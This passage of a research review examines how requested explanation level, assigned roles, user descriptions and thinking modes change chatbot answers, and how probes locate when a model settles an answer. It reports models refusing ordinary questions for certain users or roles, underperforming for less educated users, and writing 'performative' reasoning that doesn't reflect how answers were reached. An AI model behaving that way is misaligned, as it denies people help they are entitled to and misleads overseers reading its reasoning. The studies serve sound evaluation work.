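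This experiment can't show whether a model's own answer depends on the level of explanation requested. The prompt told the models to use only the report and the question, so they already had the answer. When someone asks for a simple explanation without supplying a report, the model has to find the answer as well as simplify it. The fact count also gives a trivial detail the same weight as an essential warning.

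### Intended and perceived level

Readers often can't tell which education level a model's explanation is meant for. In *ELI-WHY* (Joshi, He and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 answered "why" questions for people with an elementary-school, high-school or graduate education. Participants guessed the intended level of its explanations for 400 questions. The majority guess was right about half the time, compared with a third for random guessing. For 40 of the questions, the researchers also collected explanations for each level from websites, and participants identified the level of 79% of those correctly.

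Most of GPT-4's explanations looked suitable for high school students. When the prompt named no level, its explanations were about as long and as hard to read as its high-school ones, so someone who asked for an expert explanation may have received something close to the default. In a second study, people with graduate degrees in physics found an explanation that was both informative and intended for their level for only 19% of questions.

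The study used a 2023 version of GPT-4, and newer models may do better. The prompt also told the model to take on the role of an expert, so the study tests the requested level and the role together.

One of its automated measures comes closer to testing whether the answer changes. It classifies explanations by whether they describe how something happens or what purpose it serves. For example, a plant sheds pollen because its anther tips dry out, but also to reproduce. GPT-4 described how something happens in 54.8% of its elementary-school explanations and 63.5% of its graduate ones. So the kind of explanation must have changed on at least 8.8% of questions, and on more if some changes went the other way.

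Both statements about pollen are true, so they don't contradict each other. But a reader can learn what triggers the release of pollen only from the first.

### Giving the chatbot a role

The evidence about roles is more direct because researchers can give the model multiple-choice questions and count correct answers. In *Playing Pretend*, Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) tested six older models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o3-mini, o4-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models answered the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond and 300 harder-than-usual questions about engineering, law and chemistry from MMLU-Pro. Each model answered each question 25 times per prompt.

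Of the twelve prompts, one assigned the model no role, and eight assigned it the role of a world-class expert in a field such as physics, law or history. The other three roles were a layperson, a young child who sometimes mixes things up, and a four-year-old who thinks the moon is made of cheese.

On GPQA Diamond, no expert role significantly improved any model's accuracy, even when the expert's field matched the question. Telling Gemini 2.5 Flash to be a young child raised its accuracy by 9.8 percentage points, the only significant gain. With dozens of comparisons, a single result like this could be due to chance.

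The results on MMLU-Pro were similar, except that Gemini 2.0 Flash improved with five of the expert roles. It scored 8.9 points higher in the engineering expert role. None of the other five models improved significantly with an expert role, and scores fell significantly in nine comparisons.

All the prompts, including the one without a role, came with a system prompt that described the model as "a very intelligent assistant". The comparison therefore shows what an expert role adds to that description. An expert role might help more if the description were removed.

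Assigning models roles with little knowledge often reduced their accuracy. On GPQA Diamond, o4-mini did worse in all three of these roles, and GPT-4o did worse as a toddler. On MMLU-Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse as a toddler and as a layperson.

These losses don't show that simple explanations are less accurate. A model told to play a four-year-old with false beliefs may be following instructions when it gives a wrong answer, but a request to explain something to a four-year-old gives it no such reason to be wrong.

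Assigning a role can also make a model refuse to answer. When Gemini 2.5 Flash was given the role of an expert in an unrelated field, it declined to answer in an average of 10.56 out of 25 runs per question, usually on the grounds that it lacked the relevant expertise. Basil and colleagues also observed large changes in both directions on individual questions, which are not visible in the averages.

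### Telling the chatbot who is asking

*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) is the best-known early test of how describing the reader affects a model's answers. It gave three models a short biography of the user, followed by multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, and SciQ, which covers school science. All three models were less accurate on TruthfulQA when the biography described a less educated user than with no biography.

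Those biographies differed in much more than education. One described a neuroscientist from Boston, and another a man from a small Texas town who fishes and fixes old cars. A follow-up therefore used pairs of biographies with very similar language and identical hobbies, changing only the education level. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on SciQ.

| Model | No biography | US, high education | US, low education | Iran, high education | Iran, low education |
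|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.2 | 96.0 | 95.4 |
| Claude Opus (2024) | 95.6 | 94.1 | 91.7 | 94.8 | 69.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 88.7 | 67.4 | 74.3 | 77.0 | 66.0 |

GPT-4's accuracy didn't differ significantly between the biographies. Claude's was 2.4 points lower for the less educated American and 25.5 points lower for the less educated Iranian than for their more educated counterparts. Llama 3 did much worse with any biography than with none, and its score for the highly educated American was among its lowest. Its losses may come more from the added text than from the details about education.

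Claude lost some points because it refused to answer. In the wider set of experiments, it refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% of questions without a biography. It declined to tell one such user when ovulation usually occurs, although it answered the same question correctly for others.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues interpret many of Claude's replies as condescending or mocking, but in some of them Claude seems to have taken the user's biography as a role to play. Asked about investing, it wrote, "In my village, we do not worry about such complicated money matters." Asked about amniotic eggs, it replied as someone who knew about car repair and had never heard of them. At least some of the errors may therefore have come from confusing "I am" with "act as", rather than from simplifying the answer for the reader.

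A user's wording can affect the reply even when the prompt includes no biography of the user. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, gave 34 open-weight models requests for writing help, worded at different levels of English fluency. The quality of the replies differed substantially between the least and most fluent requests. Since these were writing tasks, the result doesn't show whether answers to factual questions would change too.

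### Fewer basic facts for experts

*Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that models write more complex language for users they represent as experts, and notes that the content may change as well as the style. In advice about smoking, people who claimed expertise often received fewer of the basic facts.

Yousefi, Aiersilan and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, asked six models four questions about quitting smoking. Each question followed one of twelve descriptions of the user, which combined four ages with three levels of expertise. The models answered each combination five times. A program searched the replies for seven categories of fact: nicotine replacement, prescription drugs, behavioural therapy, withdrawal symptoms, health risks, quit-lines and stopping abruptly.

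The researchers repeated the experiment with a system prompt that set a minimum of facts for every user but let the model adapt its tone and vocabulary. In the table, a positive number in the second column means novices received more facts than experts. The last two columns give averages for all users and exclude the pregnancy question.

| Model | Facts for novices minus facts for experts | Facts out of 7, no system prompt | Facts out of 7, minimum set |
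|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.43 | 3.71 | 5.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.99 | 4.10 | 4.66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.53 | 5.01 | 5.14 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.52 | 6.14 | 5.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.34 | 4.41 | 5.77 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.20 | 4.86 | 6.05 |

Length doesn't explain the pattern. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote slightly more for experts than for novices, and the two Claude models wrote about the same amount for everyone. GPT-5.5 wrote 562 words for experts and 388 for novices, but its expert answers contained only 0.2 more of the basic facts on average.

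Yousefi and colleagues suggest that the models assume an expert already knows the basics. That assumption is reasonable if the user wants a discussion between specialists, but a lung doctor who asks how to quit smoking may want the same practical advice as anyone else.

Expertise may not have caused the difference, because the descriptions also varied in other ways. The 40-year-old novice was an office manager who smoked a pack a day, while the 40-year-old expert was a lung specialist who had hidden the habit for years. Claude Sonnet's reply to the specialist discussed the shame that healthcare workers feel about smoking and included only two of the seven facts. The mention of secrecy could have prompted that reply as easily as the mention of expertise.

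The word search may also miss a fact that a reply to an expert puts in unusual or more technical terms. The researchers didn't check the general fact counts against human readers.

Novices and experts also received different recommendations. Claude Haiku referred novices to a doctor or another authority in 61% of replies, compared with 9% for experts. GPT-5.5's recommendations also varied with age. It named prescription drugs in 22% of replies to 16-year-olds and 88% of replies to 40-year-olds. Some of that gap may be justified because, under US guidance, there is too little evidence to recommend these drugs to minors, but a chatbot could still mention them and explain why they aren't recommended.

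With the minimum-facts prompt, the number of facts increased significantly in four of the six models, barely changed in Gemini 2.5 Flash and fell in Grok 4.3, whose replies shrank from 622 words to 296. The difference between the number of facts given to novices and to experts narrowed in three of the five models that had given experts fewer. The increases are less impressive because the prompt named five of the seven categories that the program then counted.

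### When a missing condition changes the answer

Every simple explanation leaves something out, so an omission doesn't by itself make the answer different. For example, most people who ask why the sky is blue don't need to know that the scattering of light by air is inversely proportional to the fourth power of its wavelength.

Advice can depend on the reader's circumstances. Suppose someone asks whether varenicline, a prescription drug, is recommended for quitting smoking. An expert-level reply might say that it acts on nicotine receptors and is recommended for adults, except during pregnancy. A chatbot could simplify this by leaving out the receptors, the exception or both.

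| Reader | Full reply | Receptors left out | Pregnancy left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult who is not pregnant | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended |
| Adult who is pregnant | Not recommended | Not recommended | Recommended |

A simpler answer can omit any mention of the receptors without changing the advice, but if it omits the exception for pregnancy, a pregnant reader gets the opposite advice, even though the remaining sentence is true of most adults.

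A simplified reply gives the same answer as the full one if both recommend the same thing in all circumstances that could apply to the reader. A chatbot can safely leave out pregnancy if the conversation shows that the reader is 68. With no information about the reader, it should keep the exception, which needs only a few plain words: "Don't take it if you're pregnant."

A limit on length can cause the same omission. A grader who records only "yes" or "no" will miss it, and counting facts can miss it too. One of the questions in the smoking experiment was how to quit while pregnant, and without the system prompt the models named prescription drugs in 62% to 90% of their replies. Yousefi and colleagues treat these as recommendations, but their program counts a drug's name even when the reply warns against it.

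The minimum-facts prompt included an exception for pregnancy. With this prompt, Grok named the drugs in 12% of replies, down from 90%. The other five models kept naming them but advised pregnant users not to take them. The program would have given the same score to a reply recommending varenicline as to one advising against it, but a manual spot-check found no reply that recommended any of the drugs.

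Omissions can also leave accuracy scores unchanged. In *MIRA*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) wrote 60 low-risk medical questions in many versions, in English and Chinese. Some versions used correct medical terms and a clear structure, while others suggested that the user knew little about medicine. No version asked for a simpler explanation, but the five models may have adjusted their replies to how much the user seemed to know.

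Another model scored each reply from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) on how much important information it left out or weakened. Wording that suggested little medical knowledge raised this score by an average of 0.117 points, equivalent to about 12 in every 100 replies becoming one point worse and the rest staying the same. Colloquial wording by itself made almost no difference.

The choice of model mattered much more than the wording. Average scores ranged from 2.16 for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 2.95 for Llama 3.3 70B. Instructing the models to keep the medical content constant reduced omissions in four of the five, but slightly increased them in DeepSeek V4 Pro.

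Two medically trained reviewers checked 230 of the replies and found no factual errors, so the true error rate for similar replies is probably below about 1.3%. The wording of the question affected how complete the replies were, but there was no sign that it made them false. Xu and colleagues did not test whether the missing information affected anyone's understanding or decisions.

For some questions, even a small omission would matter. One of the 60 questions is when doctors can rely on watching an animal for ten days after a possible rabies exposure. A reply that described this method correctly in simple words but left out the conditions for using it would not answer the question.

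## Chatbots that reason before they reply

A chatbot that reasons before it replies may reach its answer during that reasoning. The explanation mode might then affect only how the chatbot presents that answer.

*Thinking with Nothinking Calibration* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) includes an example from a 32-billion-parameter open-weight model in DeepSeek's R1 family, whose reasoning researchers can read in full. The model had to find the highest original price Carlos can afford for shoes if he has $43, the shoes are 20% off, and 7.5% sales tax applies to the reduced price. In its reasoning, the model divided 43 by 1.075 and got about 39.95 instead of 40, then divided by 0.8 and got $49.94. Its reply used a correct equation, 0.86 × *P* = 43, which gives $50, but gave 43 ÷ 0.86 as about 49.94. The model had probably carried that number over from its reasoning, so a shorter or simpler reply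 would probably have contained the same mistake. When the researchers made the model skip its reasoning, it used the same equation and got $50.

Write *h* for the hidden reasoning. The earlier formula becomes

P(*a* | *x*, *m*) = Σ P(*h* | *x*, *m*) × P(*a* | *x*, *m*, *h*).

If the hidden reasoning reaches an answer and the reply always repeats it, the second factor is the same in every explanation mode. The request can then change the answer only through the first factor, by changing the hidden reasoning, because the request is already in the prompt when the reasoning begins. For example, a model asked to explain a medicine to a child might select the facts a child needs during its hidden reasoning and leave out an exception.

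In the microeconomics experiment, asking for a complete explanation barely changed the length of the hidden reasoning, but the content may still have changed. Lei and colleagues found that models with thinking turned on wrote far more before answering open-ended questions than before answering yes/no questions. The questions also differed in other ways, so this is only weak evidence that the requested form of answer affects the reasoning.

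The reply can also differ from the hidden reasoning. If the reasoning ends with "yes, unless you have kidney disease", a brief reply may be only "yes". *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found a similar gap in open-weight models given prompts with hints. The reasoning often acknowledged a hint that the visible answer left out, while the reverse was rare.

### Crossing hidden reasoning with explanation modes

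An experimenter could find out which of these things happens by asking the same questions in three explanation modes (brief, step by step and expert level), with hidden reasoning on and off. Each of the six conditions would need repeated runs. The experimenter would then calculate the excess disagreement between explanation modes separately for reasoning on and reasoning off.

| Excess disagreement, reasoning off | Excess disagreement, reasoning on | Likely explanation |
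|---|---|---|
| High | Near zero | Hidden reasoning settles the answer whatever the mode |
| High | High | The request changes the hidden reasoning, or the reply departs from it |
| Near zero | High | The request changes the hidden reasoning |
| Near zero | Near zero | The mode changes only the presentation |

The questions would have to be hard enough that the model still makes mistakes when it reasons. Otherwise the modes could agree just because the model gets everything right.

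If disagreement stayed high with reasoning on, an experimenter could run a further test on an open-weight model by taking the reasoning it wrote for a brief reply and inserting it after a request for an expert-level one. If the model then gave the same answer as in its brief reply, the original difference probably arose in the reasoning. If it gave its usual expert-level answer, the request must have affected the reply directly.

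It is unclear whether anyone has run all six conditions. Lei and colleagues tested six models with thinking on, with thinking off, and with thinking off plus a request for steps, which brought back visible reasoning. They didn't test a request for steps with thinking on, or any expert-level replies. The Wharton researchers asked reasoning models for steps, but they reported accuracy rather than how many answers flipped.

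### Why turning reasoning off is difficult

Even on models that let developers turn reasoning off, the switch may not remove all of it.

*Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared Qwen3-8B, which has a thinking switch, with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older model without one. It tested both on competition mathematics (AIME24 and MATH500) and science questions (GPQA). Each cell gives accuracy and average output length.

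| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B, thinking on | Qwen3-8B, thinking off | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | 63.3%, 11,395 tokens | 24.0%, 4,062 tokens | 6.7%, 1,729 tokens |
| GPQA | 59.1%, 7,451 tokens | 47.9%, 1,365 tokens | 30.2%, 775 tokens |
| MATH500 | 92.8%, 4,384 tokens | 82.9%, 958 tokens | 59.9%, 703 tokens |

With thinking off, Qwen3-8B left its reasoning section empty but reasoned in the visible reply. In one geometry problem, it wrote "Wait — this is not correct" partway through, then gave a wrong answer. Another model, used as a judge, detected reasoning in 92% to 100% of the replies that three Qwen3 models wrote with thinking off.

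A control word in the prompt turns thinking on or off, and the model learns to respond to it from training examples. Because the same network learns both ways of replying, training it to reason at length can also affect its replies when thinking is off. Wang and colleagues call this leakage between the two settings.

However, the prompt in the geometry example tells the model to "reason step by step", so visible steps in the reply aren't evidence of a faulty switch. If the other problems came with the same instruction, the 24% on AIME24 measures accuracy with visible steps, and accuracy without steps could be much lower. Words such as "wait" and "hmm" are better evidence of leakage. They appeared 184 times in Qwen3-8B's AIME24 replies with thinking off, and never in the older model's replies.

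Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Path-Lock Expert*, tried to separate the thinking-on and thinking-off settings by giving each its own copy of some of the network's layers. They compared this design with ordinary training on a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters. On AIME24 with thinking off, words that signal second-guessing, such as "wait", fell from 6.01 to 0.35 per reply, and accuracy rose from 35.3% to 44.7%. The replies still averaged 4,101 tokens, down from 8,665. A model may therefore write long solutions with thinking off even when it rarely uses such words.

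### Moral verdicts with and without thinking

In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) asked for the same form of explanation throughout and changed only the thinking setting. Five models judged 100 scenarios, such as whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one worker instead of five. The prompt asked for a verdict, a confidence rating, the ethical framework behind the verdict, and two or three sentences of reasoning. Each model judged each scenario three times per setting, and Madur compared the majority verdicts.

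Madur measured agreement between the models with Krippendorff's alpha, which allows for agreement by chance:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ.

Here *D*ₒ is how often two models disagree, and *D*ₑ is how often they would disagree if all the verdicts were shuffled at random. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance. The published figures imply that with thinking off, two models disagreed on about 9.7% of scenarios on average, against about 44% expected by chance, so alpha was 1 − 9.7/44 = 0.78. With thinking on, alpha was 0.79.

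This doesn't show that each model kept its own verdicts, because alpha would stay the same even if all five models reversed every verdict when they reasoned. Madur reports the reversals within each model separately.

| Model | Average reasoning tokens, thinking on | Verdicts that flipped | Ethical frameworks that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 1% | 9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 6% | 11% |
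| Gemini 3 Flash | 532 | 1% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 912 | 8% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2,639 | 9% | 15% |

Each model therefore gave the same verdict with and without thinking on 91% to 99% of scenarios. Some of the flips are probably noise, because verdicts also varied among the three identical runs on 0 to 7 of the 100 scenarios, depending on the model and setting. With seven such scenarios, chance alone would be expected to flip up to about five majority verdicts. DeepSeek's eight flips and Qwen's nine probably include some real changes, but GPT-5.5's six could all be noise.

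The thinking settings also differed widely between models. Claude's 33 tokens are enough for only a sentence or two, so its 1% is little evidence of what longer reasoning would do. Gemini's thinking couldn't be turned off completely, so its lower setting was minimal thinking. Token count alone doesn't explain the flips, since Gemini wrote about six times as much reasoning as GPT-5.5 but changed fewer verdicts.

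Madur then looked at the 21 scenarios on which the models had disagreed with thinking off. Alpha for these scenarios rose from 0.08 to 0.23 with thinking on. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from −0.05 to 0.36, so the true effect could be zero, and Madur describes the result as suggestive. Because the scenarios were selected for disagreement, some would probably show more agreement in a second test even with thinking still off. Repeating the thinking-off runs would show how much of the rise comes from this selection.

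All five models had agreed on the other 79 scenarios with thinking off, so agreement could only stay the same or fall. With thinking on, one model disagreed with the rest in four of those scenarios.

Thinking may also make verdicts less sensitive to irrelevant details. Madur wrote ten groups of scenarios, and the scenarios within each group differed only in details such as a person's nationality or age. DeepSeek gave inconsistent verdicts in three groups with thinking off and one with it on, while GPT-5.5 and Qwen each went from two to one. Changes of one or two groups are too small to establish a general effect.

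In all five models, the stated ethical framework changed more often than the verdict. A model might call diverting the trolley permissible both times and give a utilitarian reason the first time and a duty-based one the second. But the framework labels also varied more than the verdicts across identical runs, differing on 4 to 22 scenarios, so thinking may not have caused all of these changes.

### Where thinking helps and where it hurts

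In *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026), models answer 100 questions meant to be easy for people but misleading for chatbots. One question is whether to walk or drive when returning a rental car to an agency across the street. The answer is to drive, because the car has to be there, as in the car-wash question.

Thinking raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 70.7% to 74.0% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 77.3% to 80.3%. The table shows the change in percentage points for six of the 20 types of question.

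| What the question tests | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising an indirect request or sarcasm | +26.7 | +33.3 |
| Noticing an answer stated in the question | +20.0 | +20.0 |
| Avoiding stereotyped assumptions | 0.0 | +20.0 |
| Reading a key word correctly, such as "exactly" | +13.3 | −20.0 |
| Following nested negations | −13.3 | 0.0 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions about physics | −26.7 | 0.0 |

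Tang suggests that the losses come from overthinking, where a model first reaches a correct answer and then reasons its way to a wrong one. The evidence for this is weak. Each type has only five questions, and although Tang describes ten runs per question, the published totals of 300 answers per model imply three. A model that went from always right to always wrong on one question would lose 20 points for that type. Claude's loss on key words could therefore come from one question, and GPT-5.4 improved on the same type. The first two rows are more convincing because both models gained at least 20 points.

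Small changes in accuracy can again hide larger changes in answers. GPT-5.4 gave ten more correct answers with thinking on, but at least 23 of its answers changed, based on the gains and losses for each type of question. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) found that thinking changed accuracy by at most 2 points when models predicted how particular people had answered a survey, but this doesn't show how many predictions changed.

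Thinking can also change an answer when neither version is clearly wrong. For example, if all the students passed an exam, it is literally true that some of them passed, but in conversation "some" usually suggests "not all". *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) reports that thinking affects how models interpret "some" and "or".

### A mistake that thinking doesn't remove

*Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) describes a mistake that models make with reasoning on or off. In one test, colleagues in a workplace chat disagree about what share of its customers a company keeps. An analyst estimates 75% from 2,400 accounts, with a 95% confidence interval of 74.97% to 75.03%. A simple calculation for a sample of that size gives roughly 73.3% to 76.7%, so the analyst's interval is far too narrow.

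When the six models reviewed an analyst's claim with impossible statistics by itself, they identified the problem at least 95% of the time. But when they had to combine the claim with three conflicting estimates, they gave it almost as much weight as one with a plausible interval. Across three subjects, Claude Opus 4.5 moved its estimate 68% of the way from the other sources' average to the analyst's number when the statistics were valid, and 67% when they were impossible.

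Sometimes a chatbot noticed the problem in its reasoning but didn't change its conclusion. In the customer example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 questioned the statistic in 29.4% of its reasoning texts, but still endorsed the analyst in 48% of those. In one case, the analyst claimed 49% and the others' estimates averaged about 82%. Sonnet called the analyst's interval suspicious, then estimated 52% to 55%.

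Pradhan and Goley report the same pattern with reasoning disabled. So a model can give similar answers with and without reasoning because it makes the same mistake both times.

Telling the models to check the statistics helped some of them. The weight that Opus gave the analyst fell by 24 percentage points when the statistics were impossible and by 5 points when they were valid. Pradhan and Goley conclude that no prompt made the models properly selective, because trust in valid evidence also fell. Even so, Opus distinguished impossible statistics from valid ones much better than before.

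### Using disagreement as a warning

Wu and colleagues' method, JointThinking, has a model answer each question twice, once with thinking and once without. If the answers match, the method keeps that answer. If they differ, the model receives both and reasons again, with a reminder that both may be wrong.

The researchers tested several R1 models on the 1,319 school mathematics problems of GSM8K. To make the models skip their thinking, they filled the reasoning section with the sentence "Okay, I think I have finished thinking." The percentages below are calculated from the researchers' counts of right and wrong answers before any reconsideration.

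| Model size (parameters) | Answers differed | Wrong when answers matched | Thinking answer wrong when they differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 22.4% | 7.1% | 56.4% |
| 7 billion | 15.1% | 4.6% | 55.3% |
| 14 billion | 10.4% | 3.9% | 62.8% |
| 32 billion | 6.4% | 3.4% | 62.4% |

For the largest model, 42 of 1,234 matching answers were wrong, compared with 53 of the 85 thinking answers that had no match. Disagreement was therefore a strong sign of error. But the 42 shared mistakes made up 44% of all the thinking errors, and the method accepted them without further checking.

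On the harder MATH500 problems, when the answers with and without thinking disagreed, the one without thinking was more often wrong. But for the three larger models, the thinking answer was still wrong in 33% to 41% of disagreements, compared with 5% to 7% of cases where the answers matched.

JointThinking raised the largest model's accuracy on GSM8K from 92.8% to 96.3%. However, accuracy also rose to 95.1% when the model always reconsidered its first thinking answer and was not given an answer produced without thinking. Most of the improvement may therefore come from reconsidering the first answer.

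Answers can also differ between two runs with thinking on. Over eight repeats with the 7-billion-parameter model, Wu and colleagues found that two thinking runs disagreed on 11.6% of GSM8K problems, while a thinking run and a run without thinking disagreed on 15.5%. Much of the disagreement on GSM8K would therefore have appeared without changing the setting. Matching answers were wrong 5.5% of the time for two thinking runs and 4.8% for one run of each kind. (Wu and colleagues print 4.90% and 4.06% because they divided by all the problems instead of only those with matching answers.)

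The gap was wider on MATH500, where two runs with thinking disagreed on 10.1% of problems, while a run with thinking and a run without it disagreed on 25.1%. Wu and colleagues didn't compare repeated runs without thinking, so the excess disagreement is unknown for both benchmarks.

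## When the model settles on its answer

If a model has in effect chosen "yes" before it starts writing an explanation, the explanation's length shouldn't affect the answer much. If it works out the answer as it writes, the length and level of the explanation could easily matter. Researchers have therefore looked for the point in a reply, or in hidden reasoning, after which the answer stops changing.

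### Three ways to find that point

The simplest method is forced answering. The experimenter cuts off the reasoning partway, adds words such as "The final answer is", and records what the model writes next. In the problem about bags of pens, a model might give 45 if stopped after 408 and the correct answer, 41, if stopped after 369. Repeating this before the first sentence of reasoning and after every sentence gives a series of answers. If the series is 45, 45, 41, 41, 41, the answer settles at the third position.

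Forced answering shows the answer the model would give at that moment. But the model was not about to answer, so the words added to force an answer may produce a guess that played no part in its reasoning.

A probe avoids this problem because it doesn't interrupt the model. As the network processes a token, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations. The experimenter records them at a fixed point, such as the end of the prompt, for several hundred questions, and notes which answer the model later gave to each. For yes/no questions, a simple probe is the difference between the average activations for the two answers:

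**w** = **μ**(yes) − **μ**(no).

The probe rates "yes" as more likely when the activations for a new question point more closely in the direction **w**. Researchers often score a probe by its AUC, which is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen "yes" case above a randomly chosen "no" case. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

A probe can score well even if the model hasn't chosen an answer. Suppose a model is asked whether a sentence about someone using an iPhone during the battle of Iwo Jima contains an anachronism. By the end of the prompt, the activations probably represent both a battle in 1945 and a modern phone. A probe trained on many such sentences can learn that this combination goes with "yes". The model might not reach an answer until later, when it compares the dates in its written steps.

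Steering tests whether the direction that the probe found has any effect on the answer. The experimenter adds a multiple of **w** to the activations while the model writes:

**x**′ = **x** + α**w**.

If a positive α turns "no" into "yes", the direction can affect the answer. But a large enough push in any direction can disrupt a model, so the experimenter also needs to try pushes of the same size in random directions. Even if those don't have the same effect, the model may normally reach its answer in another way.

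### Answers a probe can read before the reasoning

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) used all three methods on five small Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models. The models answered yes/no questions about anachronisms, logic, social behaviour and sports. Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the probe read the activations at the colon, before the model had written anything.

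The table shows the results for Gemma 2 9B. For the last two columns, the researchers took 50 questions per task that the model had answered correctly and replaced its steps with either three dots or steps that implied the wrong answer.

| Task | Probe score (AUC) | Accuracy, direct | Accuracy, with steps | Answers changed by dots | Answers changed by wrong steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.999 | 87.4% | 87.8% | 2% | 70% |
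| Logic | 0.878 | 65.4% | 89.6% | 20% | 38% |
| Social behaviour | 0.996 | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0% | 18% |
| Sports | 0.956 | 77.8% | 89.0% | 52% | 54% |

The probe scored at least 0.98 on anachronisms and social behaviour for all five models, and above 0.9 on sports for four of them. It scored between 0.69 and 0.88 on logic, where written steps tended to help most. This is consistent with the models working out logic answers while they write.

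A probe may be able to read an answer before the model has settled on it. In the sports row, the probe predicted Gemma's eventual answers well, but more than half of the correct ones changed when dots replaced the steps. Either those answers depended on the steps or the dots confused the model. For 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, the dots changed no more than 20% of answers. Wrong steps had more effect. They changed 70% of Gemma's answers about anachronisms, even though the probe had predicted those answers almost perfectly.

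For every model and task, steering along the probe's direction flipped answers more often than steering in random directions. The difference was clearest in the two largest models, mainly because random steering affected them less.

Some explanations changed to fit the new answer. In one sports example, steering towards "yes" led the model to write that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In other cases, the explanation stayed correct but the conclusion contradicted it. One model was told that limes are the cheapest fruit on a stand. It repeated this, then called the statement "Limes is the cheapest" implausible.

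Cox and colleagues had GPT-5-mini classify a random sample of 200 explanations for wrong answers that steering had caused. It classified 47 as making false claims that supported the conclusion, 40 as making true claims that didn't support it, 108 as making false claims that didn't support it either, and five as sound. On a second pass, GPT-5-mini gave the same label in 81.5% of cases. The largest group is simply bad reasoning, and it became more common as the steering got stronger. Steering may have flipped some answers by damaging the model generally, although the comparison with random directions suggests that damage can't explain all the flips.

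The researchers also kept steering while the model wrote its final answer, so they may have pushed the last word towards "yes" or "no" without changing anything the model had settled earlier. That could explain the reply about limes. Stopping the steering just before the answer would help to show whether it changed what the model had settled earlier or only the last word, but Cox and colleagues left that test for later work.

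Their results were weaker for GPT-OSS 20B, a model trained to reason before it replies. The probe still scored above 0.9 on anachronisms but did considerably worse on the other tasks than it had with the other models. Even on anachronisms, where the probe could read the answer, steering along the probe's direction had a negligible effect compared with steering along random directions. Cox and colleagues suggest that reasoning models depend more on what they write, though a different steering method might have worked better.

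In *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The model answered simple arithmetic questions, such as whether the sum of four numbers is even, in a fixed format that put the verdict at the end. At each token, the researchers compared the model's probabilities for the two possible verdicts. They counted its preference as stable once the eventual verdict had a probability of at least 88% and stayed ahead until the model wrote it.

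On the even-or-odd questions, the model gave its verdict after about 43 tokens, and its preference became stable about 17 tokens before that. When the question was which of two sums is larger, the verdict came after about 37 tokens, and the preference became stable 31 tokens before it. The model got 84.4% of these comparisons right, and its preference also settled early in some of the comparisons it got wrong. Steering changed the probabilities but did not reliably change the verdict.

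Zhang and colleagues also found that a probe trained on some prompt wordings worked less well on another. A probe trained on step-by-step replies may therefore be less accurate on brief or expert-level ones. An experimenter comparing explanation modes would need to train and check the probe on each mode.

### Easy questions settle sooner

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They compared results on MMLU-Redux, where most questions call for recall, with results on GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions. At each point in the reasoning, they tried to predict the final answer by using a probe, by forcing the model to answer immediately, and by having Gemini 2.5 Flash read the text so far and report whether it indicated an answer.

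On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start, while the text usually didn't indicate an answer until later. On GPQA, all three methods started near chance and improved at similar rates. The contrast was sharper for DeepSeek-R1 than for GPT-OSS.

In 215 of DeepSeek-R1's 522 MMLU replies, the probe's confidence in the final answer started at 90% or higher and never fell below 90%. On a question about the meaning of "New World Order", the reasoning went through all four options three times without any change in the probe's confidence. Boppana and colleagues call this performative reasoning, because the text reads like a search for an answer that the probe can already identify.

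Another reply shows a genuine change. It answers a question about printing part of a list in Python 3, which would have a different answer in Python 2. The probe first predicted the Python 2 answer, then switched at about the point where the difference came up in the reasoning. In general, steps where the model reconsidered, backtracked or had a sudden realisation were about half as common in replies where the probe stayed confident throughout.

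Boppana and colleagues report that stopping the reasoning once the probe is confident enough saves up to 80% of tokens on MMLU and 30% on GPQA with similar accuracy. They also describe settings for DeepSeek-R1 that save 68% and 50% and keep 97% of the original accuracy. If a model can stop that early with little loss, most of the omitted text wasn't necessary for its answers.

### Changes of answer along the way

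In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) forced the model to answer after every sentence of its reasoning. They counted a change of answer as short-lived if the model returned to its earlier answer within a few sentences. The table gives their results for Qwen3-4B.

| Task | Answer never changed | Short-lived changes per question | Tokens after the last change |
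|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 58.6% | 2.02 | 555 |
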